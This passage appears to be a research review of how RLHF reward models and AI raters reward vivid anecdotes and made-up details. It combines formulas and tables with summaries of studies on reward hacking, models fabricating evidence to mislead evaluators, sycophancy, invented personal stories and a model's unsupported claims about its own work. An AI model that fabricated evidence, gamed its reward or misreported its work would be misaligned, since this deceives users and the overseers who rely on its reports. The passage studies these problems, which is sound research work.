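A reward model can learn to reward anecdotes even from raters who don't care about them. Suppose, hypothetically, that raters look only for useful advice and pick the more useful of two answers 75% of the time. Suppose also that better writers happen to use more anecdotes, so that when only one answer in a pair has an anecdote, it is the more useful one 60% of the time. The share of comparisons that the answer with the anecdote wins is then

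$$0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.55$$

The same 55% would result if raters had a slight taste for anecdotes and ignored everything else.

A reward model that measured usefulness perfectly would fit these votes using usefulness alone and add nothing to the score for an anecdote. But usefulness is harder to detect than an anecdote. The less accurately the reward model measures usefulness, the more it adds for the anecdote, up to about 0.2 points.

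This shortcut does little harm while the answers come from the same writers, because the anecdote is a clue to quality. It fails once a language model trains on the score, because the model can raise its score by adding a story like Dennis's without improving the advice. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about formatting, which a model can change much more easily than the quality of its content.

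Some of a reward model's biases come from the language model it is built from, rather than from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that ten leading reward models differed in the human values they favoured, partly because of the language models they were built from. A reward model could inherit a bias towards anecdotes in the same way.

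### How a 55% preference becomes an 86% habit

During RLHF, the language model is trained to maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point, β log(π/π<sub>start</sub>). Once the model has done this as well as possible, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every answer. If one answer still had an advantage, the model could gain by making it more likely, which would increase its penalty until the advantage disappeared. Solving for the probabilities gives the optimal trained model:

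$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by *e* to the power of its reward divided by β. The term *Z*(*x*) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A small β lets the model move far from its starting point, and a large β holds it close. When comparing two answers, *Z*(*x*) cancels out:

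$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B \mid x)} \times e^{(r(x,A) - r(x,B))/\beta}$$

In a hypothetical example, a model answers a question about backups with a vivid story 10% of the time and with plain advice 90% of the time. Raters choose the vivid answer in 55% of comparisons, which gives it a reward advantage of about 0.20. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a vivid answer by *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, a probability of about 45%. With β at 0.05, the multiplier is *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, and the probability rises to about 86%.

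The multiplier equals the raters' odds, 55 to 45, raised to the power of 1/β. At β = 1, the multiplier is simply those odds, and the share of vivid answers reaches only 12%. At β = 0.1, the odds are raised to the tenth power.

A penalty for inaccuracy can cancel out this effect. The table shows the final share of vivid answers if their stories are invented and the reward model deducts points for that.

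| Points deducted for invention | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 23% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 4% | 1% |

A deduction of 0.2 exactly offsets the reward for vividness, so the share stays at 10% whatever the value of β. This happens when raters notice inventions just often enough for the vivid answer to win half its comparisons. If the deduction is smaller, stronger optimisation magnifies the remaining advantage, and if it is even slightly larger, stronger optimisation pushes the share towards zero.

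The penalty for inventing a case works only if the reward model can distinguish invented cases from true ones, but it has only the text and can't look up Claire or Amina. If raters marked down Claire's story but not Amina's, a reward model that couldn't distinguish them would lower both scores slightly. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out to test a similar hypothesis about references, since a fabricated citation looks as well supported as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it.

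The example also rests on several assumptions:

- The vivid and plain answers are equally good apart from the story. Answers of each kind can vary in quality, as long as they vary in the same way.
- The reward model learns the 55% preference correctly and keeps its scores on the Bradley–Terry scale. If developers rescale the rewards, the same β has a different effect.
- Training reaches the optimum. In practice it usually stops earlier, so these percentages show where training is heading and not where it ends up.
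- The starting model sometimes writes vivid answers. Multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.
- The penalty always measures drift from the original model. If developers train in two rounds and measure drift in the second from the end of the first, two rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one at 0.05.

### Pairs that differ in a single feature

The clearest way to find out what a reward model rewards is to change one thing in an answer and score it again. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

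Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were about their own field. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half.

People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 47.5%, which is far more often but still not an overall preference for jargon. The gap was smallest for list formatting, which both people and the reward models favored.

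Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the cause in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, almost the same as the 55% in the hypothetical example.

Jargon may have gained credit by association, because it accompanied better answers. In the training data, the answer with jargon won slightly more than half the time, but when jargon was the only difference, people chose that answer only about a fifth of the time. The comparison isn't conclusive, because different people judged different answers, and the training data also include pairs in which researchers deliberately constructed the worse answer.

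The findings on vagueness complicate the worry about vivid stories because they show nearly the opposite of a preference for concrete detail. The reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs. In one example, a vague answer about a research field mentioned data, applications, challenges and future directions without explaining any of them, and it beat an answer that described particular methods. A reward model that favours broad coverage might even score Dennis's story lower because it takes space that could mention three more kinds of backup.

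To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the worse one. They then trained the reward models to keep preferring the better answer. With 500 to 1,000 new examples for each feature, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. It rose by about four or five points for lists and for agreement with the user, which the models had not favoured more than people did before this training. Changes that small could be chance. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns more generally that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another.

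All four reward models had learned from the same 2024 data, and style affects newer ones much less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that, between that generation and the next, an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.3 to 86.5 on the hardest part of a test that pits substance against style. But *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models, including the newer Skywork model, and still found problems with length, overconfidence and agreement with the user. Overconfidence is the most relevant of these to invented cases, which usually come without hedging.

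### From biased pairs to a biased model

Zhang and colleagues traced a bias from the preference pairs to the finished language model. They removed every answer containing a list from a set of preference data and trained a reward model on the rest. This model was neutral about lists. Given 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for a list, it chose the list 51% of the time. The researchers then added pairs that also differed only by a list, with the list version always the preferred one. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time, and at 0.7% it chose them 77.5% of the time. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the share of bold answers chosen from 57.5% to 88%.

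A few hundred votes can therefore change a reward model's preferences, but these votes were unusually likely to have an effect because they all agreed and nothing else in the data contradicted them. Real votes on anecdotes would be mixed, and the answers being compared would also differ in many other ways.

Next, Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to train language models. In one method, a language model wrote five answers to each prompt and learned from the best and the worst, as ranked by the reward model. All four models trained this way used more bold text and more lists than the model they started from. One of them was trained with the reward model that had no added pairs in its data. That reward model had only a slight preference for bold text (57.5%) and almost none for lists (51%). The formula predicts the extra bold text from this slight preference. The extra lists suggest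 that there was also another cause. Perhaps the highest-scoring answers tended to contain lists for other reasons.

The bias increased more when the language model kept writing new answers during training for the reward model to grade. After 20,000 prompts, a model trained this way was about as biased as one trained on 60,000 prompts with answers written in advance. Once a model picks up a habit, it writes more answers that show it, and the reward model then rewards those too.

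These experiments used a β of 0.1 for one training method and a starting value of 0.01 for another. At 0.01, the formula predicts that even a 55% preference for a feature would make it appear in almost every answer. The reward model chose bold text 83% of the time, but in the experiments that kept grading new answers, bold text appeared in no more than about a quarter of the answers. Real training evidently stops far short of the optimum the formula describes.

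In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) adjusted the final layer of a reward model so that its scores depended less on features such as length and confidence. They then used the original and edited versions to train two small language models. Training with the edited version led to less padding and flattery, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers as similar in quality. Since the two versions differed only in that layer, the experiment is good evidence that a reward model's biases cause habits in the language model.

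Liu and colleagues also show that a reward model can represent people with unusual tastes badly. On a set of Arena votes in which people preferred the shorter, plainer answer, five unedited reward models agreed with those people only 20% to 51% of the time. Any model that has learned the average taste will do poorly on votes chosen for going against it.

Together, these studies support the fourth premise for formatting, length and flattery, but none of them trained a model on a preference for stories. Training might make stories common more slowly than bold text, because a model can add bold text to any answer without changing the content, while a story has to fit the question.

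### When an AI rater does the judging

When an AI rater supplies the reward, its biases enter training directly. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 generally favored formatting more than people did. When two answers were the same except for a link, GPT-4 Turbo chose the one with the link about 87% of the time. People voting in Arena showed no such preference.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested features closer to vividness. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 comparisons. For each feature, a language model removes it from the better answer and adds it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checks that the better answer is still better. The score is the share of a judge's originally correct choices that become wrong after the change.

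Three of the twelve features are especially relevant. "Sentiment" means emotional wording, such as calling a fact wonderful and exciting. "Concreteness" means specific details, including figures and technical terms. "Authority" means citing a source, which may not exist. One example cites volume four of an imaginary reference work to support the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. The table covers six of the 18 judges and includes length for comparison.

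| Judge | Sentiment | Concreteness | Authority | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.3% | 45.5% | 28.2% | 66.0% |
| Prometheus 7B, fine-tuned for judging | 51.4% | 68.6% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| o4-mini | 8.3% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.5% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 11.2% |
| Reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Base | 9.3% | 38.2% | 11.7% | 31.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B version | 4.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 15.5% |

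All three features often misled the weaker judges but rarely misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet or the Skywork reward model. Zhou and colleagues found that models that reason before answering were harder to mislead, as were reward models trained on larger and cleaner sets of preferences. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Some of the changed choices are probably noise from the rewriting. Across the nine features that apply to reward models, the Skywork model switched from right to wrong on 288 pairs and from wrong to right on 243, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Gemini's check may also make strong judges look better than they are, because it discards any pair in which the added feature misled Gemini.

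Low scores on this test don't rule out the kind of small bias that training enlarges. One answer in each pair is clearly better, so a judge picks the worse answer only if the added feature outweighs a real difference in quality. The Skywork model scored the better answer about nine points higher on average. An extra 0.2 points for a touching story would almost never reverse that ranking, but it could decide between two drafts that give the same advice, and a language model produces many such drafts during training.

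The judges were also tested against cheerful wording and extra figures, not stories about people. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* looks at AI raters' preferences more broadly, comparing people's votes with the choices of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs. All three models favoured answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to favour the latter. Answers that framed a situation in terms of personal growth and resilience, rather than emotion and empathy, did at least seven percentage points worse with the models than with people.

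AI raters may therefore favour concrete and emotional writing, both parts of vividness, more than people do. But a "measurable process" is more like a weekly backup schedule than the story of Dennis's ruined thesis. The researchers also left out prompts with an objectively correct answer, so the results don't show whether AI raters would trade accuracy for either quality.

The models agreed with people on about 70% of pairs and with each other on about 82%. Developers who combine several AI raters can cancel out biases specific to one model, but not a bias that all of them share.

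### Points for made-up details

The most direct evidence on invention comes from *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), which searched for unknown biases in the same Skywork reward model that did so well on JudgeBiasBench. A language model proposed features that the reward model might favor, and other models rewrote answers with and without each feature. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the reward but Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that it made the answer worse. A language model then suggested variations on the most promising features for another round.

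For prompts about plausible-sounding events that never happened, the researchers' search found a preference for short, unsourced quotations attributed to a named official or agency. They therefore tested a broader feature, "specific hallucinated details" that weren't obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but Claude preferred the version with the details only about 16% of the time.

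This bonus is more than ten times the 0.2 points in the hypothetical example, though the two scales aren't directly comparable because Skywork's scores are so spread out. The bonus is also compatible with Skywork's good results on JudgeBiasBench, where good and bad answers were typically nine points apart. An extra 2.52 points would seldom lift a bad answer above a good one, but it would usually determine which of two otherwise similar answers scored higher. If a model invented such details in 10% of its answers and was then trained on this reward with β as high as 1, the formula predicts that it would end up inventing them in about 58%.

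Wang and colleagues caution that a language model may never learn some of the biases they found, because its own answers rarely contain the feature being rewarded. For example, they found that on questions about politics, the reward model gave about 0.4 extra points to answers with three spaces between words. If a model typed triple spaces in one answer in a million, then even with β at 0.1, training would raise that to only about one in 17,000. Language models invent details much more often than they type triple spaces, so the bias towards invention is more likely to matter.

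The experiment covers one family of reward models and only prompts that invite invention, because the user asks about something that never happened. The size of the bonus could be quite different for real questions, such as those about migraine tablets or backups, which don't invite invention. The rewriting may also have changed more than the details, although the researchers used three rewriting models to reduce that risk.

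Whether a reward model rewards invention may depend on whose ratings it learned from. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew the company's policies better. To find out what each had learned, they trained a language model to write rubrics and rewarded it when an AI rater following the rubric made the same choices as the reward model.

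One of the best rubrics for the ordinary users' reward model lists concrete material such as code, names and steps as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies", and ranks it above accuracy. It also lists caution and refusals to guess as things the reward model may penalise. The experts' rubric includes a penalty for "fabricated specifics" and recommends a minimal refusal over an "invented narrative". By these standards, the story about Claire would probably gain points from the ordinary users' reward model and lose points from the experts' model.

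The rubrics are only approximate summaries, reproducing about 76% of the choices made by the ordinary users' reward model. The two groups also rated different prompts and answers, so differences between the raters may not fully explain the contrast. Sodhi and colleagues warn that the ordinary users' reward model could amplify hallucinations unnoticed, but they didn't train a language model with each reward model and count how often each one hallucinated.

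## Whether trained models invent cases and evidence

The Skywork reward model gave extra points for made-up details, but researchers have to examine a language model's own answers to learn whether training leads it to write more of them. Most researchers who have compared answers before and after training counted false or unsupported claims of every kind. Such a count would include an invented patient like Claire, but also a wrong battery size or an exaggerated death toll, so a higher count doesn't show that models invent more people.

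### Made-up evidence for wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small models before and after RLHF. In the question-answering task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers first trained Llama 2 7B on sample arguments, then applied RLHF in two separate runs, one using a reward model trained on Arena votes and the other using one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. A third run rewarded a programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

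Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage on the screen. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

| Training run | Rise in evaluators' approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
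|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the runs, so most of the extra approval was undeserved.

Some of the wrong answers came with fabricated evidence. One question was about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model chose the wrong answer and backed it with what looked like quotations from economic studies. According to one, open access would add $25.8 million a year, or 0.03%, to Australia's GDP. If $25.8 million were 0.03% of GDP, Australia's economy would be $86 billion, less than a tenth of its real size at the time. An evaluator still agreed with the answer because of its "statement and statistics".

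The model had also fabricated evidence before RLHF, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and evaluators found the later fabrications more convincing. Wen and colleagues didn't count the fabrications, so their study doesn't show whether they also became more common. Their examples are statistics and quotations, not stories about people, which fits the experiments on political persuasion, where models changed more minds with many claims than with anecdotes.

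### What the models could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems they found when they reran the code from this work. The training program cut each passage off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. They asked GPT-4o to compare the short and full versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the short ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage.

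With this setup, the language model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so there was almost nothing to reward except a persuasive argument. In the rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model in this position will guess and then fake quotations to hide that it doesn't know the answer.

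They then repaired the run that used Arena votes. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave both models the full passage, and had the language model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the experiment with human evaluators, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors would be.

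The original team defended the missing passages as realistic, since human judges often can't read a long source either. That is a weak reason to generalize the results to RLHF as a whole, because a developer who wanted correct answers would give the model the source text.

But the faulty setup resembles Claire's case more closely than the repaired one does. A reward model scoring advice on migraine tablets has no patient records to check, and the language model usually has no patient to describe. If a convincing patient story earns a higher reward anyway, the language model can supply one only by inventing it. The original results may therefore be relevant to questions where the evidence is unavailable, even if they exaggerate the danger for questions a model can answer.

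### Filling in a product description

To tell whether a model invents something, researchers need to know what information it was given. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled this information in *Machine Bullshit* by using a simulated shop. An assistant had a table of product features, and a customer who saw only the prices asked for a particular feature. The researchers varied what the table contained about that feature for the cheapest product. They tested Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction, and used another language model to classify the answers.

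The results for Llama 3 8B are the share of answers claiming that the cheapest product had the feature.

| The feature in the assistant's table | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the table didn't mention the feature, the untrained version left open whether the feature was present 62.3% of the time, and the trained version did so 9.7% of the time. Multiple-choice questions on the same features suggested that the trained model could still tell which claims its information supported. Training had mainly made what the model wrote to customers depend less on that information.

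A small preference in the ratings could in principle produce a change this large. The rise from 20.9% to 84.5% multiplies the odds of an unsupported claim by about 21. For an optimally trained model, that requires a reward advantage of about three times β. If β is 0.1, the advantage is 0.3 points, enough to win about 57% of comparisons. This is only an illustration, since the real reward may have favoured the claim much more strongly and training may have stopped short of the optimum.

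Liang and colleagues also looked for four kinds of misleading text. Empty rhetoric is flowery language without content, such as praising a car for its "style, charm, and adventure". Weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "studies suggest". Paltering is using true statements to mislead, and unverified claims are assertions without support. All four became more common after RLHF, but the increases were much smaller outside the shopping scenario.

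| Kind of text | Increase in the shop | Increase across 100 other assistant roles | Increase on political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

These figures depend on a language model's labels for qualities that people disagree widely about. Agreement among human annotators was 0.03 to 0.18, not far above chance. The language model matched the majority of annotators on 70% to 90% of answers, and on every answer where at least 80% of them agreed.

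Claire would probably count as an unverified claim, but the study has no separate figure for invented people. Empty rhetoric is closer to the emotional side of vividness. It became more common, but it had no measurable effect on how well customers' purchases suited them.

After RLHF, paltering had the strongest association with worse purchases. That association nearly doubled, from −0.49 to −0.89 on the researchers' scale, while the one for unverified claims hardly changed (−0.58 before and −0.53 after). Robert's story is true but makes a rare side effect look typical, so a chatbot that used it to discourage someone from taking the tablets would be paltering. A model trained to please users could therefore mislead them badly using only real cases, and counting invented cases would not detect this.

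### Competing for simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete for the approval of a group, whereas the assistant in the shop dealt with one customer at a time. Two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 chose between them.

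GPT-4o-mini played all 20 members of the audience, each with a different personality, and explained their choices. The simpler of the two training methods trained the model to imitate the versions that most of the audience had chosen. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Neither method used a reward model or the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

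Models trained with text feedback won 50.5% to 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. GPT-4o then compared each text with its source and flagged faults. The table shows the share of texts with each fault before and after this training.

| Task and fault | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
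| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The best-known result is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts to about 49 in a test set of 1,024 articles. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 28.9%, even though its posts also became more popular with the audience, so more false claims evidently weren't necessary to win readers.

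Some of the paper's headline comparisons are also misleading. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, the summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes from Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen.

The examples show models adding concrete details. In one sales pitch, a model trained with text feedback described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", which makes the product easier to picture, but the product description didn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing in Quetta put the death toll at 80, while the article gave "at least 78", a difference that could be rounding. The fault counts combine such details with every other kind of false claim and don't list invented customers or witnesses separately.

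El and Zou tested one result with human participants, who chose between pitches by the trained and untrained versions of Llama. The trained version won 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so people shared some of the simulated customers' taste. The experiment doesn't show which features they liked, but false details can't explain much of the advantage, because fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product.

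### Training for warmth

Developers can also change a model's style without a reward, by training it to imitate rewritten answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot answers from real conversations rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, including Llama 70B and GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers.

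The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the model and the test. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average rise was 7.43 points. It reached 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

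Three of the models also went through the same training with answers rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone is unlikely to have caused the warm models' errors. The cold and warm answers may have differed in more than warmth, but the contrast is still good evidence that the warm style increased errors.

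These errors differed from the Claire example, however. In an illustrative exchange, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees but doesn't invent a case to support the claim. The warm models' answers were also shorter than the original models', averaging 734 characters compared with 877, which left less room for anecdotes. Ibrahim and colleagues counted wrong answers and didn't look for invented people or experiences.

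Their experiment also doesn't show that human ratings make models warm. Cheng and colleagues examined five preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were slightly less warm than the rejected ones. If a chatbot is both warm and inaccurate, its developer may have trained it to be friendly because that suited the product, regardless of what raters preferred.

### Counting invented experiences

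*Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) counted how often a chatbot invented personal testimony in long, personal conversations, where talking about itself can build rapport. When the conversation invited the chatbot to share something in return, it made up part of a life story on about 40% of its turns, including pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup. A single instruction removed the behaviour.

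The rate is high, but the material was designed to draw out such replies. A user who describes a breakup and asks whether the chatbot has been through one is much more likely to get a made-up story than a user who asks about backups. Chen also found no clear evidence either way on whether the invented backstories make users more dependent on a chatbot. The result shows that models readily invent experiences in some conversations, but without a comparison from before preference training, it can't show that ratings caused this.

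Another way to identify inventions is to have models write about a life that somebody can check. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) examines a gift book of 366 daily first-person entries about a professional author's life. The author drafted the entries with a chatbot, whose documented inputs were a template and a quotation for each day. The author then checked the scenes in the book against the record of that life, which no outside fact-checker could do as well because the events were private. But the template asked for memories without supplying any, so the book is a poor guide to how often a chatbot invents scenes when the user wants plain advice.

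Researchers could use the design of the simulated shop to detect invented patients without having to check whether people like Claire exist. They could give a model a complete file on a migraine tablet, containing trial results but no patients' stories, and ask it to advise a user from the file alone. Any named patient in the answer would then be invented, at least relative to the file. Repeating the test after each stage of training would show when invented patients became more common, though the base model would need the request in a form it could continue, such as the opening of an advice column.

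### Stories in the training text

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a September 2026 research session in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables of results along with three unsupported claims about the project. It misdescribed what a program did, stated that a paper lacked an instrument, and based an analysis of likely criticisms on a structure it hadn't checked. It presented these claims as confidently as the real numbers, and acknowledged making them up when the author challenged them. Preference training could have caused this, but so could anything else that shaped the model, and it is rarely possible to tell from a fabricated claim what caused it.

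The most obvious alternative explanation is the text that models learn from before any rater is involved. In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) propose that models learn the conventions of human storytelling, including heroes, conflicts and resolutions, and reproduce them even when nobody has asked for a story. People organise even therapeutic writing around a main character and a change in that character's life, so this pattern also appears in training data well outside fiction.

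The paper by Rigby and colleagues reviews other research and contains no new measurements. Much of its evidence concerns related subjects, such as how models play villains or how narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour. They also acknowledge the serious objection that RLHF changes a model so much that its later habits can't simply be attributed to its original training text.

Some of the evidence on fabrication supports their idea. The question-answering model that Wen and colleagues trained already made up evidence before RLHF. Chen's examples also look like ordinary human conversation, where people often respond to a story about a breakup with one of their own. A model that had only learned to continue such conversations would make up a similar story.

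Training text may not be the whole explanation, though. If it were, models should tell stories about as often as people do, but in the conversations that Poungpeth and colleagues collected, models' replies included testimony from ordinary people less often than Reddit comments on the same posts did. Reddit isn't a fair sample of what models learn from, but the comparison suggests that later training may suppress anecdotes overall. Raters could cause this by preferring lists and direct advice, even if their ratings also made the remaining anecdotes more polished.

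### Requests that call for invention

A prompt can also make a model invent evidence, without any change in its training. *Tailored Truths* (2025) reports an attempt to get arguments containing false statistics from models, most of which were expected to refuse. Most did refuse when the request mentioned deception or manipulation. When the prompt instead told them to use data and statistics, "including made-up ones if necessary", most complied, including well-known commercial models.

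Models also invent evidence without permission when a request assumes there is something to find. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), researchers planted absurd phrases in documents and asked a model to list them. When given a large batch of documents at once, the model reported phrases that weren't in any of them, such as "telepathic squirrel" and "flying pancake". It gave each one a page number, a supposed quotation from the original and an explanation. The invented phrases were similar in style to the planted ones, so the model had apparently inferred what kind of answer the task called for.

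A request for "a real example of someone this tablet helped" creates similar pressure. If the model has no such example, the only honest answer is to say so, but an invented patient fits the request much better. Asking only what to expect from the tablet creates less of this pressure, so researchers should count invented cases separately for the two kinds of request.

The role a prompt assigns also affects how often models make unverified claims. When Liang and colleagues instructed models to serve both a user seeking honest advice and an institution with its own interests, unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no change to the models themselves. A company whose chatbot invents satisfied customers may therefore need to check the chatbot's instructions before blaming the raters.

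### When a guess costs nothing

Tests and automatic rewards can encourage invention through their scoring. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining when

$$p - c(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

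If wrong answers carry no penalty (*c* = 0), even a 1% chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should guess only when its chance of being right is above 50%, and if it loses three points, only above 75%. A model trained without a penalty learns to supply a plausible date or name whenever it lacks the real one, even if no rater prefers the invented answer.

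In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that human ratings have the same effect because raters mark down refusals and expressions of doubt, so training favours a confident answer whether or not the model has grounds for it. People in both PRISM and Arena gave refusals lower ratings, which supports the claim about raters.

DeVilling's examples are less persuasive than the argument. In one, a model without access to a clock gives the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM and backs down when the user objects. In human writing, questions about the time are usually answered with a time, so a base model might well give the same reply. In another example, the model writes code for a library that doesn't exist, but the user had called the library "hypothetical" and asked for code that used it. DeVilling does not compare models before and after RLHF.

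Scoring of this kind explains invented facts better than invented people, because a lucky guess can match the correct date, but no answer key includes an invented person like Claire. A rubric could still reward inventing her if one criterion is that the answer illustrates its advice with a concrete example. An AI rater that can't check the example will give an invented patient the same credit as a real one. In that case the incentive comes from the person who wrote the criterion, who may have had the sensible aim of helping readers understand.

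### Gaps and embellishments

The rival explanations differ on where inventions should appear. If models invent because guessing is rewarded or because a prompt requires something they don't have, they should do so where information is missing, and most of the measured cases occur there. The shop assistant claimed features that its table didn't mention, the question-answering model quoted from passages it had barely seen, and the auditing model reported phrases from documents it had failed to search properly.

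Dennis doesn't fill that kind of gap, because the advice to back up a laptop every week is complete without him, and the model could leave him out without admitting ignorance. If models invent people because raters like vivid stories, cases like his should become more common after preference training, even on questions the model can answer fully. The watch case is the closest example, since the pitch would have worked without naming a material, but it is one detail in one sales pitch, and it was rewarded by a language model acting as the audience.

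## Ways to make accuracy count in the ratings

A developer who wants a model to stop inventing people like Dennis and Claire can change the instructions to raters, the help raters get, the reward, or the rules for the finished model. Changing the instructions is the cheapest option.

### Stricter instructions

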